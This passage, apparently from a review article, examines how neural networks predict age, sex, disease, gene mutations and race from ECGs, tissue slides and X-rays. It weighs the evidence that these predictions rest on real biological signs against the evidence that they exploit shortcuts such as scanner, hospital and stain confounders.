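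| Model | Age error (years) | Sex (AUC) | Death within five years (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network on the full ten seconds | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Network on the average heartbeat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Network on the rebuilt heartbeat | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Network on the 80 factors | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Weighted sum of the 80 factors | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Model that also draws the typical heartbeat for each age, sex or risk | 10.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

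The weighted sum recovered 77% of the full network's above-chance performance for sex and 70% for death. The smallest version of the autoencoder, with 18 factors, is the closest in size to FactorECG. A weighted sum of its factors predicted sex with an AUC of 0.80, which is 68% of the full network's above-chance performance. Patlatzoglou and colleagues therefore found a clear loss of performance, whereas earlier studies had indicated that factors from an average heartbeat could match ordinary networks.

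For sex, compressing the data into factors causes the smaller part of that loss. A network using the 80 factors still reaches an AUC of 0.91, which drops to 0.84 when the model can only add up each factor's separate contribution. Much of the signal therefore lies in how the factors combine, as it did with Hughes and colleagues' decision trees.

The rest of the loss comes from details that the autoencoder discards. Networks trained on the rebuilt heartbeats did worse, even though these heartbeats differed from the originals by only 0.006 millivolts on average. A QRS complex is often around one millivolt tall. Patlatzoglou and colleagues suggest that the missing details could include spikes from pacemakers and faint activity from other muscles. A network might use such details to predict an outcome without detecting anything about the disease itself.

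### Newer predictions and other hospitals

Researchers have since extended the method to many other conditions, including some that affect the structure of the heart. In a Mayo study that Siontis and colleagues describe, a network detected hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle that is often inherited, with an AUC of 0.96. It also did well on patients whose ECGs looked normal. For one 21-year-old woman, it gave a 72.6% probability of the disease before surgery to remove the excess muscle and 2.5% afterwards, although her ECG looked more abnormal after the operation. Her result suggests that the network does more than measure how abnormal a trace looks, though one patient is weak evidence. Another group reported AUCs of 0.94 for high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, 0.86 for protein deposits in the heart and 0.77 for a floppy mitral valve.

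Heat maps for models that detect hypertrophic cardiomyopathy concentrate on the part of the trace where the ventricles recover, according to *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a September 2026 review. The review says poor interpretability is still probably the most common objection to these models, because doctors often can't tell whether a prediction comes from the heart's physiology or from a quirk of the data.

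In complete heart block, signals from the atria stop reaching the ventricles, and the heart may stop. Sau, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiography for Complete Heart Block Risk Stratification*, trained a network to predict new cases from ECGs taken at least a month earlier. For cases within a year, its AUC was 0.889. Doctors now look for a blockage in two of the branches that carry the signal through the ventricles. That sign had an AUC of 0.594, which recovers only 24% of the network's improvement over chance. But it is a yes-or-no finding, and a combination of measurements like the one Hughes and colleagues built might recover much more.

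Many teams now train one large network, called a foundation model, on a big collection of ECGs, often without diagnoses. They then adapt it to particular tasks instead of training a separate network from scratch for every condition. Autoencoders can serve the same purpose. *Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes* took an autoencoder trained on 1.1 million ECGs, mostly from Dutch patients, and adapted it to ECGs from 41,927 UK Biobank participants.

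Results vary widely on populations outside the training data. Sau and colleagues' network ranked people by their risk of heart block better in UK Biobank than in the Boston hospital that supplied its training data, scoring 0.936 and 0.836 on a version of the AUC that accounts for when people fall ill. Kim, Kwon and colleagues trained a sex model on American ECGs and got AUCs of 0.92 in Britain and 0.89 in Brazil. The age model they tested had a correlation with real age of 0.83 in one Brazilian collection but only 0.53 in UK Biobank. Part of that gap probably arises because UK Biobank participants are closer together in age, so the same error in years gives a lower correlation.

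Hughes and colleagues' network for detecting weak hearts fared worse. Its AUC fell from 0.94 at Stanford to 0.88 at Columbia University's hospital in New York and 0.74 in UK Biobank, where only 96 of 34,280 people had the condition. The simpler models, tested on the same people, performed about as well at the outside sites as at Stanford, so differences between the patients can't easily explain the drop in the network's AUC. Hughes and colleagues suspect the cause is that ECG manufacturers process the raw signal in subtly different ways, although they found no such difference when they inspected the traces.

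## Gene mutations and tumour subtypes from ordinary tissue slides

Pathologists also use a long list of named signs to diagnose cancer in thin slices of tissue, but they don't normally tell from a slice which genes have mutated. Hospitals use a separate genetic test for that, which takes time and uses up more of the tumour. Doctors can use the result to choose a patient's drug. Since 2018, researchers have trained networks to predict the test's result from the slice alone.

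Laboratories usually stain the slices with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin. Haematoxylin turns the nucleus of each cell, which holds the DNA, blue or purple. Eosin turns most other things pink, including the rest of the cell and the fibres between cells. A pathologist can then see how large and irregular the nuclei are, whether the tumour cells still form glands, and how many immune cells have moved in among them. Neither dye shows the sequence of a gene, so a network can predict a mutation only if tumours that carry it look different on average, or if their slides differ for some other reason, such as coming from a different hospital.

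### Why a mutation might be visible

A mutation can change the protein that a gene encodes, and so change how the cell behaves. The gene CDH1, for example, encodes a protein that holds neighbouring cells together, and tumours that lose this protein tend to grow as loose single cells. Kather, Heij and colleagues (2020), in *Pan-cancer image-based detection of clinically actionable genetic alterations*, add that mutations in tumour cells can change the surrounding tissue.

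Tumours accumulate mutations as they grow, but only some, called driver mutations, help the cancer develop. When Kather and colleagues counted only known or suspected drivers as positive cases, their networks became better at detecting mutations in EGFR, a gene that matters for treating lung cancer. This is expected if the networks detect a mutation's effects, since harmless mutations have none. A mutation can also be associated with a certain appearance without causing it, for instance because it is more common in tumours that start from one kind of cell.

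### Learning from a billion pixels and one label

A slice of tissue measuring 20 by 15 millimetres, scanned at half a micrometre per pixel, makes an image of 1.2 billion pixels. The genetic test supplies one label for the whole image and doesn't show which parts of the tissue are relevant. The image is far too big for an ordinary neural network, so researchers cut it into tiles. Kather and colleagues used tiles 512 pixels wide, or about a quarter of a millimetre, which is enough for a few hundred cells. A 20 by 15 millimetre slice would give about 4,600 tiles.

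In the 2020 method, the team gave every tile its patient's label. If a tumour had a KRAS mutation, they trained the network to classify each of its tiles as mutated, including any that looked just like unmutated tumour. A new patient's score was the percentage of tiles that the network classified as mutated. The method works well enough when signs of the mutation appear throughout the tumour, but if only a few tiles show them, most of the training labels are misleading.

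Most newer systems use multiple-instance learning, which means learning from labelled collections of examples when nobody has labelled the individual examples. Here the collection is the slide and the examples are its tiles. One network, the encoder, turns each tile into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. A second, much smaller network gives each tile a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The computer then combines the lists:

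slide summary = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

Here h₁ is the list of numbers for the first tile, a₁ is its weight, and n is the number of tiles. A final step turns the summary into a prediction. Training adjusts the weighting network and the final step together, so tiles that help predict the slide's label get larger weights.

The weights matter most when the sign is rare. Suppose each tile has one number instead of a list, and that the number is 0.9 in the 2% of tiles that show the sign and 0.1 in the rest. A plain average over the slide is 0.116, barely above the 0.1 of a slide without the sign. If the weighting network puts half of the weight on those few tiles, the summary rises to 0.5.

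Researchers can draw the weights as a heat map, but the map has the same weakness as the heat maps of retinas. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* that a large weight shows how much a region counted, but not whether it counted for or against a mutation.

### Results from 2018 to 2020

Coudray and colleagues (2018) tried to detect mutations in the ten genes most often mutated in adenocarcinoma, the most common form of lung cancer, and succeeded with six. *Decoding pathology*, a review, reports AUCs for those six ranging from about 0.73 to 0.85, with the highest for the gene STK11. The team also got an AUC of 0.97 for telling adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma, another type of lung cancer, but pathologists already make that distinction from slides.

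The mutation results came from few patients. The AUC for EGFR was 0.826, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.628 to 0.979, so the true figure could have been anywhere from poor to almost perfect. Campanella and colleagues note that the method also needed somebody to outline the tumour by hand on each slide.

A year later, Kather's group predicted microsatellite instability, a failure of the system that corrects copying errors in DNA. The errors pile up in microsatellites, short stretches where the same few letters of DNA repeat. Doctors look for this condition because it makes a tumour more likely to respond to immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack the cancer. The AUC was 0.84 on colorectal cancers from a separate German study. The 2020 network was trained on 426 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection of tumour slides and genetic data. It reached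 an AUC of 0.89 on 379 patients from the same German study.

In 2020, two groups extended the search to many cancers at once. Kather and colleagues trained about 10,000 networks to detect hundreds of molecular changes in 14 types of cancer. In 13 of the 14, they detected mutations in at least one gene better than chance. But the results were modest, with AUCs from 0.60 to 0.78 for the eight most predictable genes in each of lung, colorectal, breast and stomach cancer. When they tested for mutations in one of these genes, BRAF, in German patients with colorectal cancer, the AUC was 0.77.

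The networks did better on traits that reflect the activity of many genes, such as how fast the cells multiply or how many immune cells have entered the tumour. This is probably because dividing cells and immune cells are visible on the slide, while a single mutation affects the tissue's appearance only indirectly. The networks could also sort tumours into molecular subtypes, defined by patterns of gene activity, with AUCs of up to 0.74 in lung cancer and 0.78 in breast cancer.

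*Pan-cancer computational histopathology reveals mutations, tumor composition and prognosis*, by Fu, Jung and colleagues, compared a neural network's learned features with genetic data for 17,396 slides from 28 types of cancer. The features correlated with driver mutations and with gains and losses of whole chromosomes. Tumours that had duplicated their entire genome shared features whatever organ they came from. This is one of the easier findings to explain, because a nucleus with twice the DNA tends to be bigger. In an interview about the study, *AI Algorithms Deduce Genetic Mutations from Biopsy Specimens*, the team expected accurate prediction to become possible for some alterations but said it "won't work for all mutations".

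### Many genes are barely predictable

The largest survey supports this. Arslan, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic pan-cancer study on deep learning-based prediction of multi-omic biomarkers*, trained networks for 1,950 combinations of a gene and a cancer type. The average AUC was 0.636. The table lists the cancers with the most genes that reached an AUC of 0.70.

| Cancer | Genes tested | Genes with an AUC of at least 0.70 | Percentage |
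|---|---|---|---|
| Endometrial | 442 | 112 | 25% |
| Colon | 250 | 62 | 25% |
| Stomach | 178 | 58 | 33% |
| Skin melanoma | 109 | 29 | 27% |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 180 | 28 | 16% |
| Breast | 128 | 26 | 20% |

Even these figures are probably too high. Arslan and colleagues saved each network at the point in training where it scored best on the held-back patients, and reported that same score. This favours lucky results, especially for genes with few mutated tumours, and the survey included genes with as few as ten. The genes with the best scores, 0.89 or more, include NUMA1 in kidney cancer and GNAS in breast cancer. If those scores held up in larger groups of patients, these genes would be interesting candidates for an unknown sign in the tissue.

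How well mutations can be detected from slides varies as much by cancer type as by gene. *Predicting Mutational Status of Driver and Suppressor Genes Directly from Histopathology* covers 23 types of tumour and reports no mutations detectable from slides in six of them. Endometrial and colorectal cancer had the most detectable genes, with 15 each, followed by stomach cancer with 13. These are also the cancers best known for microsatellite instability, which produces mutations in many genes at once, so for some of these genes the predictors may be detecting the instability rather than the individual mutation.

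Mutations in the same gene can be easy to predict in one organ and hard in another. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* lists a 2021 study of colorectal cancer with AUCs of 0.86 for microsatellite instability, 0.79 for BRAF, 0.73 for TP53 and only 0.60 for KRAS. *Artificial intelligence for biomarker prediction in gastric cancer* reports that another team reached 0.838 for KRAS in stomach cancer. The two teams used different methods and patients, so the gap may not be entirely biological. But the gastric cancer review also says that networks trained on one cancer may fail on another, which suggests that a mutation does not look the same in every organ.

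Scores also tend to fall at new hospitals. In another colorectal study listed in the gastrointestinal review, AUCs for five genes ranged from 0.645 to 0.809 on the American collection and from 0.570 to 0.775 on patients from elsewhere.

### Foundation models

The encoders have changed most since 2020. Kather and colleagues started from networks trained on everyday photographs, but researchers now use foundation models, as they do for electrocardiograms. A pathology foundation model may learn from tissue images by filling in hidden parts of tiles. A team that wants to predict a mutation then only has to train the small networks that weight and combine the tiles.

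Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*, compared 19 foundation models on 6,818 patients with lung, colorectal, stomach or breast cancer. None of these patients' slides had been used to train the foundation models. On 19 tasks that involved mutations and other molecular markers, the best two models, one of them trained on 3.1 million slides, had an average AUC of 0.73. A more elaborate way of combining the tiles than the weighting method described above raised the average across all tasks by only 0.01.

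Neidlinger and colleagues also measured how often networks built on different foundation models agreed about the same patient, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The pairs they report scored between 0.28 and 0.55. Networks built on the same foundation model but trained on different portions of the patients agreed no better, with averages between 0.24 and 0.41. Combining the two best models improved on either alone in 55% of tasks, and the team concluded that different models learn complementary features for the same label. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because predictions with an AUC near 0.7 include many near-ties that could go either way. Still, if two networks can reach similar accuracy in different ways, there may be no unique feature behind a prediction.

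Predictions improved further in 2026, though not for every gene. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) retrained ten foundation models to ignore differences between scanners and stains. Their average score on 63 slide-level tasks, including mutation prediction, rose from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100.

*Novel AI model accurately detects key gene mutations* reports an AUC of 0.766 for TP53 mutations across 32 cancer types, on 1,729 slides that the model had not trained on. This is less impressive than it looks, because a network could score well above chance just by recognising the organ. TP53 is mutated in nearly all aggressive ovarian cancers but in very few thyroid cancers.

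Networks have clearly succeeded at predicting microsatellite instability. *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, cites a pooled analysis of 30 studies in which networks detected 90% of the unstable tumours and correctly ruled out instability in 86% of the rest, with an AUC of 0.94. If 14% of patients have an unstable tumour, as in the American collection that Neidlinger and colleagues used for training, about half of the patients with a positive result would have one, and about 98% of those with a negative result would not. The review puts predictions of BRAF mutations in the same class, but describes those of KRAS, NRAS and PIK3CA mutations as still too inaccurate for clinical use.

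### A trial in lung cancer

Predicting EGFR mutations in lung cancer from slides is a demanding test, because the result determines a patient's first treatment. Doctors give patients whose tumours have these mutations a targeted drug instead of chemotherapy or immunotherapy. Full genetic sequencing takes two to three weeks, so some hospitals first run a rapid test. That test misses rarer mutations and uses up tissue from an already tiny biopsy, leaving up to a quarter of samples with too little for sequencing.

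*Predicting EGFR mutational status from pathology images using a real-world dataset* (Pao, Biggs and colleagues, 2023) had already reported good accuracy on stored slides, with an AUC of 0.870 in a study of 2,099 patients. However, only 41% of the patients its network flagged had a mutation, compared with 15% of the whole test group. The study's best network weighted tiles from the whole slide and outperformed one restricted to the tumour. The tissue around a tumour may therefore contain useful signs, although the two networks also differed in other ways.

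Campanella and colleagues built EAGLE by adapting a foundation model using 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. From May to August 2024 they ran it on new patients' samples as they arrived, in a silent trial, meaning that doctors did not act on its predictions. On 197 samples from the original tumour in the lung, its AUC was 0.890. The median wait for a prediction was 44 minutes, compared with about two days for the rapid test.

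The team used data from earlier patients to set two cutoffs in advance. A score below the lower cutoff counts as negative, a score above the upper one counts as positive, and only patients with scores in between need the rapid test. The team didn't propose to replace sequencing. The table compares three choices of cutoffs with the rapid test alone, using data from 1,685 of the hospital's patients between 2022 and 2024.

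| Method | Rapid tests avoided | Negative results that were correct | Positive results that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid test for everyone | – | 95.4% | 98.8% |
| EAGLE, strict cutoffs | 18% | 97.1% | 100% |
| EAGLE, middle cutoffs | 37% | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| EAGLE, loose cutoffs | 43% | 96.3% | 98.4% |

In a group of 197, that means 35 to 85 fewer rapid tests, with results about as reliable as before. The trial was too small to show that the results were better. It also could not show whether patients would benefit, because nobody's treatment depended on the predictions.

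EAGLE works less well on tumours that have spread. On stored slides from the same hospital, the AUC was 0.90 for the original tumours but 0.75 for metastases. Among other hospitals, the AUC was lowest in Gothenburg (0.772 on 95 slides) and highest at Mount Sinai in New York (0.870 to 0.884, depending on the scanner). When the team scanned 224 of the Mount Sinai slides on three machines, the scores from any two machines correlated at 0.83 or more, so the choice of scanner made only a modest difference.

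### Signs that pathologists already knew

Microsatellite instability, the most predictable of the common targets, was already known to have visible signs. *Deep Learning of Histopathological Features for the Prediction of Tumour Molecular Genetics* lists them. Immune cells invade the tumour because faulty proteins make it look foreign to them. The tumour also produces mucin, the main ingredient of mucus, and its cells are poorly differentiated, meaning they no longer resemble the normal tissue they came from.

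Several of the other successes also involved tissue features that pathologists can name. In the tiles their network scored highest for BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer, Kather and colleagues again found mucin and poorly differentiated cells, as earlier studies of this mutation had. The top tiles for the molecular subtypes of colorectal cancer also showed familiar features, with poorly differentiated tumour in one subtype, well-formed glands in two, and a lot of connective tissue in a fourth.

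These cases are therefore weak evidence that networks use features people can't name. A network could predict microsatellite instability well by measuring only immune cells and mucin, or it might also use finer details, and a high AUC doesn't distinguish between the two. To find out, researchers would have to score the known signs on the same slides and calculate what share of the network's performance those scores can reproduce. Hughes and colleagues' comparison allows this calculation for electrocardiograms.

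Mutations with no established visible sign would be better evidence of unnamed features, but networks predict most of them badly. *Spatial Transcriptomics-Guided Alignment Enhances Molecular Profiling in Pathology Foundation Model* (2026) describes a foundation model that also learns from maps of gene activity within the tissue. Its developers tested it on five mutations that matter for treatment. It was most accurate for the mutations with strong known effects on tissue, and those predictions held up best in other hospitals. For PIK3CA and KRAS, the scores of mutated and unmutated tumours overlapped more. Both pathologists and networks can more easily detect a mutation that changes the tissue a lot. An AUC of 0.60 for KRAS may still come from a real, unnamed sign, but such a small improvement over chance could also come from a confounder.

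EGFR falls in between. The same developers count it among the mutations with a clear effect on appearance. Pathologists have some idea of how EGFR-mutated tumours usually look, but they rely on a genetic test to detect the mutation. Campanella and colleagues examined samples of mutated tumours that EAGLE had scored low. Some contained little tumour tissue, and others looked unusual for this mutation, with many immune cells or spindle-shaped tumour cells.

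EAGLE's false positives suggest that it detects an appearance shared by several related mutations, rather than anything specific to EGFR. In the silent trial, the tumours that it wrongly scored as very likely to have an EGFR mutation had mutations in related genes, such as ERBB2, or other changes that switch on the same kind of growth signal. This evidence comes from only a handful of tumours, but a trace of one hospital's scanner or stain would be unlikely to produce such a pattern. Researchers have occasionally named a feature that a network led them to, such as tumour cells lying among fat in colon cancer, though that network predicted survival rather than a mutation.

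## The view that the models read traces of how the data were collected

A medical image also records how it was made. Scanners differ in grain and contrast, laboratories use different shades of dye, and technicians often include a metal letter to mark left or right. If most of the sicker patients were scanned on one machine, that machine's grain can help a network predict illness as much as anything in the body does. *It's easy to fool yourself* (2019), which describes confounding in microscope images of cells, argues that networks trained on raw images can exploit such cues far more easily than models built on hand-chosen measurements.

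On this view, a network that beats experts by a wide margin is more likely to have found a trace of how the data were collected than a strong bodily sign that everyone missed. Radiologists, cardiologists and pathologists have searched the body for signs for more than a century, but few have had any reason to study the grain that scanners leave in images. The argument is strongest where experts have looked hard, and much weaker where they never looked, as with sex in the retina, or where the difference is too small to judge by eye.

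A shortcut is a cue that works in the training data because of how people collected the data, and fails elsewhere. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists several that have misled diagnostic networks, including surgeons' ink marks in photographs of skin and chest drains in X-rays. A drain shows only that a doctor has already found and treated the problem. Shortcuts are a kind of confounder. Confounders are associated with both the input and the outcome, so a model can use them to predict the outcome without detecting the phenomenon of interest.

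Hospital routine often produces confounders. A patient who can stand usually faces the detector for a chest X-ray, so the beam passes from back to front. If a patient is too ill to stand, technicians usually take the X-ray from the front. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* compared the two views in 112,104 chest X-rays and found that the odds of consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, were more than three times as high in those taken from the front. A network that recognised only the direction of the beam would therefore detect consolidation better than chance. According to *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, networks that appeared to detect pneumonia and COVID-19 had learned which hospital an image came from.

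### How to catch a shortcut

Matching is one way to test whether a model depends on a confounder. Suppose a hospital has two scanners, one for emergencies and one for outpatients, and each has taken 1,000 hip X-rays. The emergency images include 100 fractures and the outpatient images 10. A network that recognised only the scanner would have an AUC of 0.72 for fracture without detecting anything about bones. Researchers could then pair each fracture with an unbroken hip from the same scanner. In this smaller set, fractures are equally common on both scanners, so that network's AUC would drop to 0.5. The AUC of a network that detects broken bone would drop little or not at all.

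Researchers can also train and test on images from a single machine, or remove a suspected cue by cropping it out or evening out the colours. These methods only work for cues somebody has thought of. External validation doesn't require researchers to guess the cue, because any purely local cue should fail in a new hospital.

### Hip fractures

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used matching on hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York. They trained one model to predict fracture and 19 others to predict facts about the patient or how the hospital had handled the case. All 20 beat chance. The AUC was 1.00 for identifying the scanner model, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture. The hospital facts alone predicted fracture with an AUC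 of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve on that.

The team then tested the fracture model on sets of about 400 X-rays, half of them with fractures. With each new set, they matched the unbroken hips to the broken ones in more respects.

| What the two groups had in common | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
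| All of these and the hospital facts, such as scanner and priority | 0.52 |

The 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may have done no better than chance. The collection process accounts for only part of the drop in performance. Age and weight are facts about the patient, and a model that detected them in the image would be using information about the body, though not about the fracture. More than half of the drop came when the team added the hospital facts to the matching. The effects of patient and hospital facts are hard to separate, because matching on symptoms also evened out the fracture rates on the two busiest scanners.

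Broken hips have a visible sign that radiologists look for in these X-rays, but the Mount Sinai model relied on other cues. A model may therefore not use a real sign even when one exists. The Mount Sinai model was crude, though. It used X-rays shrunk to 299 pixels across, reduced each to ten numbers, and learned from only 572 fracture images.

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a network that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 both on a random set and after matching, although there were fewer facts to match on. Gale's team had about twice as many training images as Badgeley's and a fracture rate of 12% rather than 3%. They had also cropped each X-ray to the hip joint, which removed many possible cues at the edges, and kept it at high resolution, which preserved the fine detail of the bone. Finding a shortcut in one model therefore does not discredit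 another model for the same task.

### Hospital signatures in tumour slides

Many networks that predict mutations learned from slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas, which came from more than 140 institutions. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify which hospital a slide came from in six types of cancer. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across the cancers. A network that had only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so differences between the patients explain little of the networks' accuracy. Standard methods for evening out stain color reduced the AUC, but it stayed above 0.85.

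A network can pick up these traces without being trained on tissue. *Biased data, biased AI* reports that features from a network trained on photographs of everyday objects identified the source hospital with 70% accuracy, compared with more than 86% for a network trained to classify cancers from the same collection.

These traces are harmless unless the hospitals also differ in the outcome, which they often do. Researchers commonly divide a collection of slides into three parts, train on two and test on the third, then rotate. If every part contains slides from every hospital, a network can learn that one hospital's shade of pink goes with a certain mutation, and the same association will raise its test score. Howard and colleagues measured this effect by comparing the ordinary split with one that kept all of a hospital's slides in a single part.

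| Target | Cancer | AUC, hospitals mixed | AUC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| RNF43 mutation | Colorectal | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| Mucin-rich tumour type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Of the 56 targets that were predictable with the hospitals mixed, 51 became harder to predict with the hospitals kept apart, and 20 were no longer predictable. Most of the targets with a well-known visible basis remained predictable, including tumour grade, the hormone receptors in breast cancer and microsatellite instability. So did several mutations, including BRAF in colorectal cancer and TP53 in three other cancers. AUC fell by an average of 0.069, which is a large drop for the many mutations that networks detect only slightly better than chance.

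Training and testing on different hospitals can also make a genuine signal look like a shortcut. Some of the mutations were rare, and a network that learns from few examples may miss a faint sign. RNF43 seems to be such a case. In *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025) trained a network on entirely different patients and tested it on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, where it reached 0.80 for RNF43 mutations. But that network was probably detecting mostly something other than RNF43.

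### Mutations predicted through their companions

Gustav and colleagues' network predicted many genetic changes in colorectal cancer at once. On 645 patients from studies it had not trained on, the AUC was 0.93 for microsatellite instability, 0.86 for RNF43, 0.78 for BRAF and 0.65 for KRAS. Apart from the instability itself, it best predicted changes that tend to occur in unstable tumours. Among patients with stable tumours, AUCs were typically between 0.60 and 0.70. BRAF scores tended to be high for unstable tumours with a normal BRAF gene and low for stable tumours with a mutated one.

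The network had mostly learned to recognize the visible features of instability, including mucin and immune cells, and used them to predict the mutations that accompany it. Leaving instability out of the training labels changed little, because those features are present in the slides whether or not anyone labels them. In one group of patients, the AUC for BRAF fell from 0.77 to 0.76.

In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) found dependencies of this kind across several cancers and types of network. The data covered more than 8,000 samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. The networks were substantially less accurate within subgroups such as high-grade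 breast cancers. For some targets, they scored just over 80%, compared with around 75% for tumour grade alone, which pathologists already record. If those figures are AUCs, grade alone achieves about four-fifths of the networks' improvement over chance.

Dawood and colleagues describe the signals as confounded, while Gustav and colleagues regard the look of instability as a shared phenotype, a set of visible traits that several linked mutations have in common. The traits are certainly biological, and no scanner or dye produces them. They still confound a prediction about BRAF, because a doctor who relied on it would misjudge patients whose tumours break the usual pattern. A researcher who studied such a network to learn what a BRAF mutation looks like would also mainly rediscover the known signs of instability.

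### Race from X-rays

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) used patients' self-reported race as the label. Self-reported race is a social category, so it is more plausible than usual that the models read traces of how hospitals treat people. Radiologists generally believe that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but the team's list of experiments includes no test of this belief.

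The team trained the networks on chest X-rays from Boston, Stanford and Atlanta. Each reached an AUC of about 0.97 or more on patients from its own source, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on patients from the other two. Networks for other images reached AUCs of 0.87 and 0.90 on chest CT scans from outside hospitals and 0.81 on mammograms.

| Information available | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
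| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-rays with no disease | 0.91–0.95 |
| Chest X-rays without the brightness that reveals dense bone | 0.945–0.960 |

The combined facts about the patient recover only about 30% of the networks' above-chance performance. But when the team trained a network on data with the same mix of diseases in every group, the AUC fell to 0.75. Balancing a collection usually means discarding images, which could explain some of the fall, so the experiment doesn't show how much disease contributed.

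The models also still worked on severely degraded images. When a filter left only fine detail, the AUC stayed high even after the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. With the opposite filter, which left only broad shading, the AUC stayed high until the blurring was severe. Predictions from images of 4 by 4 pixels were still better than chance. In most cases, one ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. When the team covered the areas that heat maps had highlighted, the AUC fell but remained at 0.67 or above. No single bone, organ or corner marker could produce this pattern.

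Gichoya and colleagues also trained networks on images from a single type of equipment, or from one hospital, to hold the collection process fixed. These networks still predicted race well. In Boston and Stanford, all patients went through the same locations and procedures, "presumably independently of race". This assumes that staff treated patients the same way regardless of race. If staff positioned patients or set the machine differently, a list of scanners would not show it.

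Later work has traced part of the signal to such differences. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that the technical conditions under which an X-ray is taken affect the predictions, and that correcting for them makes diagnostic networks less likely to miss disease in underserved groups. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, considered whether the signal lies in how many pixels have each shade of grey rather than in anatomy. Average brightness alone can't explain the predictions, since it gave an AUC of 0.50 in the 2022 experiments, but the full count of shades contains much more information.

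Some later claims go further than their evidence. In *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) suggest that networks may predict race mainly by detecting age and sex. They tested a network on sets of patients in which race and sex were more and more strongly correlated, until all the White patients were women and all the rest were men. The AUC fell from about 0.93 to 0.87, and in a similar test with age it fell to 0.85. A network that relied mainly on sex or age should have done far worse.

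*RadDiff* (2026) describes a system that puts the differences between two sets of X-rays into words. When it compared Asian patients' X-rays with White patients' X-rays, seven of its ten main descriptions of the Asian patients' X-rays stressed healthy lungs. Its developers concluded that race prediction depends largely on non-biological confounders. But a network may not use this difference to predict race. Gichoya and colleagues' AUC for Asian patients was 0.914 on X-rays with no disease, compared with 0.944 on all X-rays, so lung health can explain only a little of the performance at predicting race.

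*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) examines networks that learned information about race while being trained to diagnose disease. On X-rays from a second hospital, that information predicted race with an AUC of 0.623. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered this to 0.593, and blacking out everything except the lungs lowered it to 0.566, so some of the information came from outside the lungs. Blacking out also lowered the AUC for diagnosis from 0.742 to 0.696, whereas cropping had little effect on it.

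Most of the signal remains unexplained. A full account would have to explain why AUCs exceed 0.9 at other hospitals and in healthy lungs, and why models can make predictions from fine texture alone. The cause might be slight differences in tissue throughout the body, or machine settings that affect every pixel. The two are hard to tell apart because X-ray machines often adjust the exposure to the patient's thickness, so a setting can carry information about the body.

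### What success elsewhere rules out

The main reply to the shortcut view is that many unexplained predictors work on outside data from other machines. A cue that depends on one hospital's dyes or one scanner's grain is unlikely to predict the same outcome elsewhere unless both places share it. *Deep Learning Predicts EGFR Mutation Status from Histology Images* reports an unusually well-controlled test, in which the same 323 specimens were imaged on six scanners. Across five of the six, the network's predictions of EGFR mutations agreed in 90.4% of cases. Changing only the magnification on one scanner gave 92.9% agreement, so switching machines added little disagreement. Because the slides themselves did not change, the test rules out the scanner as the explanation, but it does not check whether the predictions depend on the dyes or the choice of patients.

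External validation cannot detect a confounder that is present everywhere. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a plan for testing a system that grades prostate cancer, warns that results will look too good whenever the validation data contain the same bias as the training data. For example, most hospitals X-ray very ill patients' chests from the front, and BRAF mutations accompany microsatellite instability wherever the tumour is. Gichoya and colleagues ran all their external tests on data from American hospitals, so a practice common in American radiology could have helped their networks in every test.

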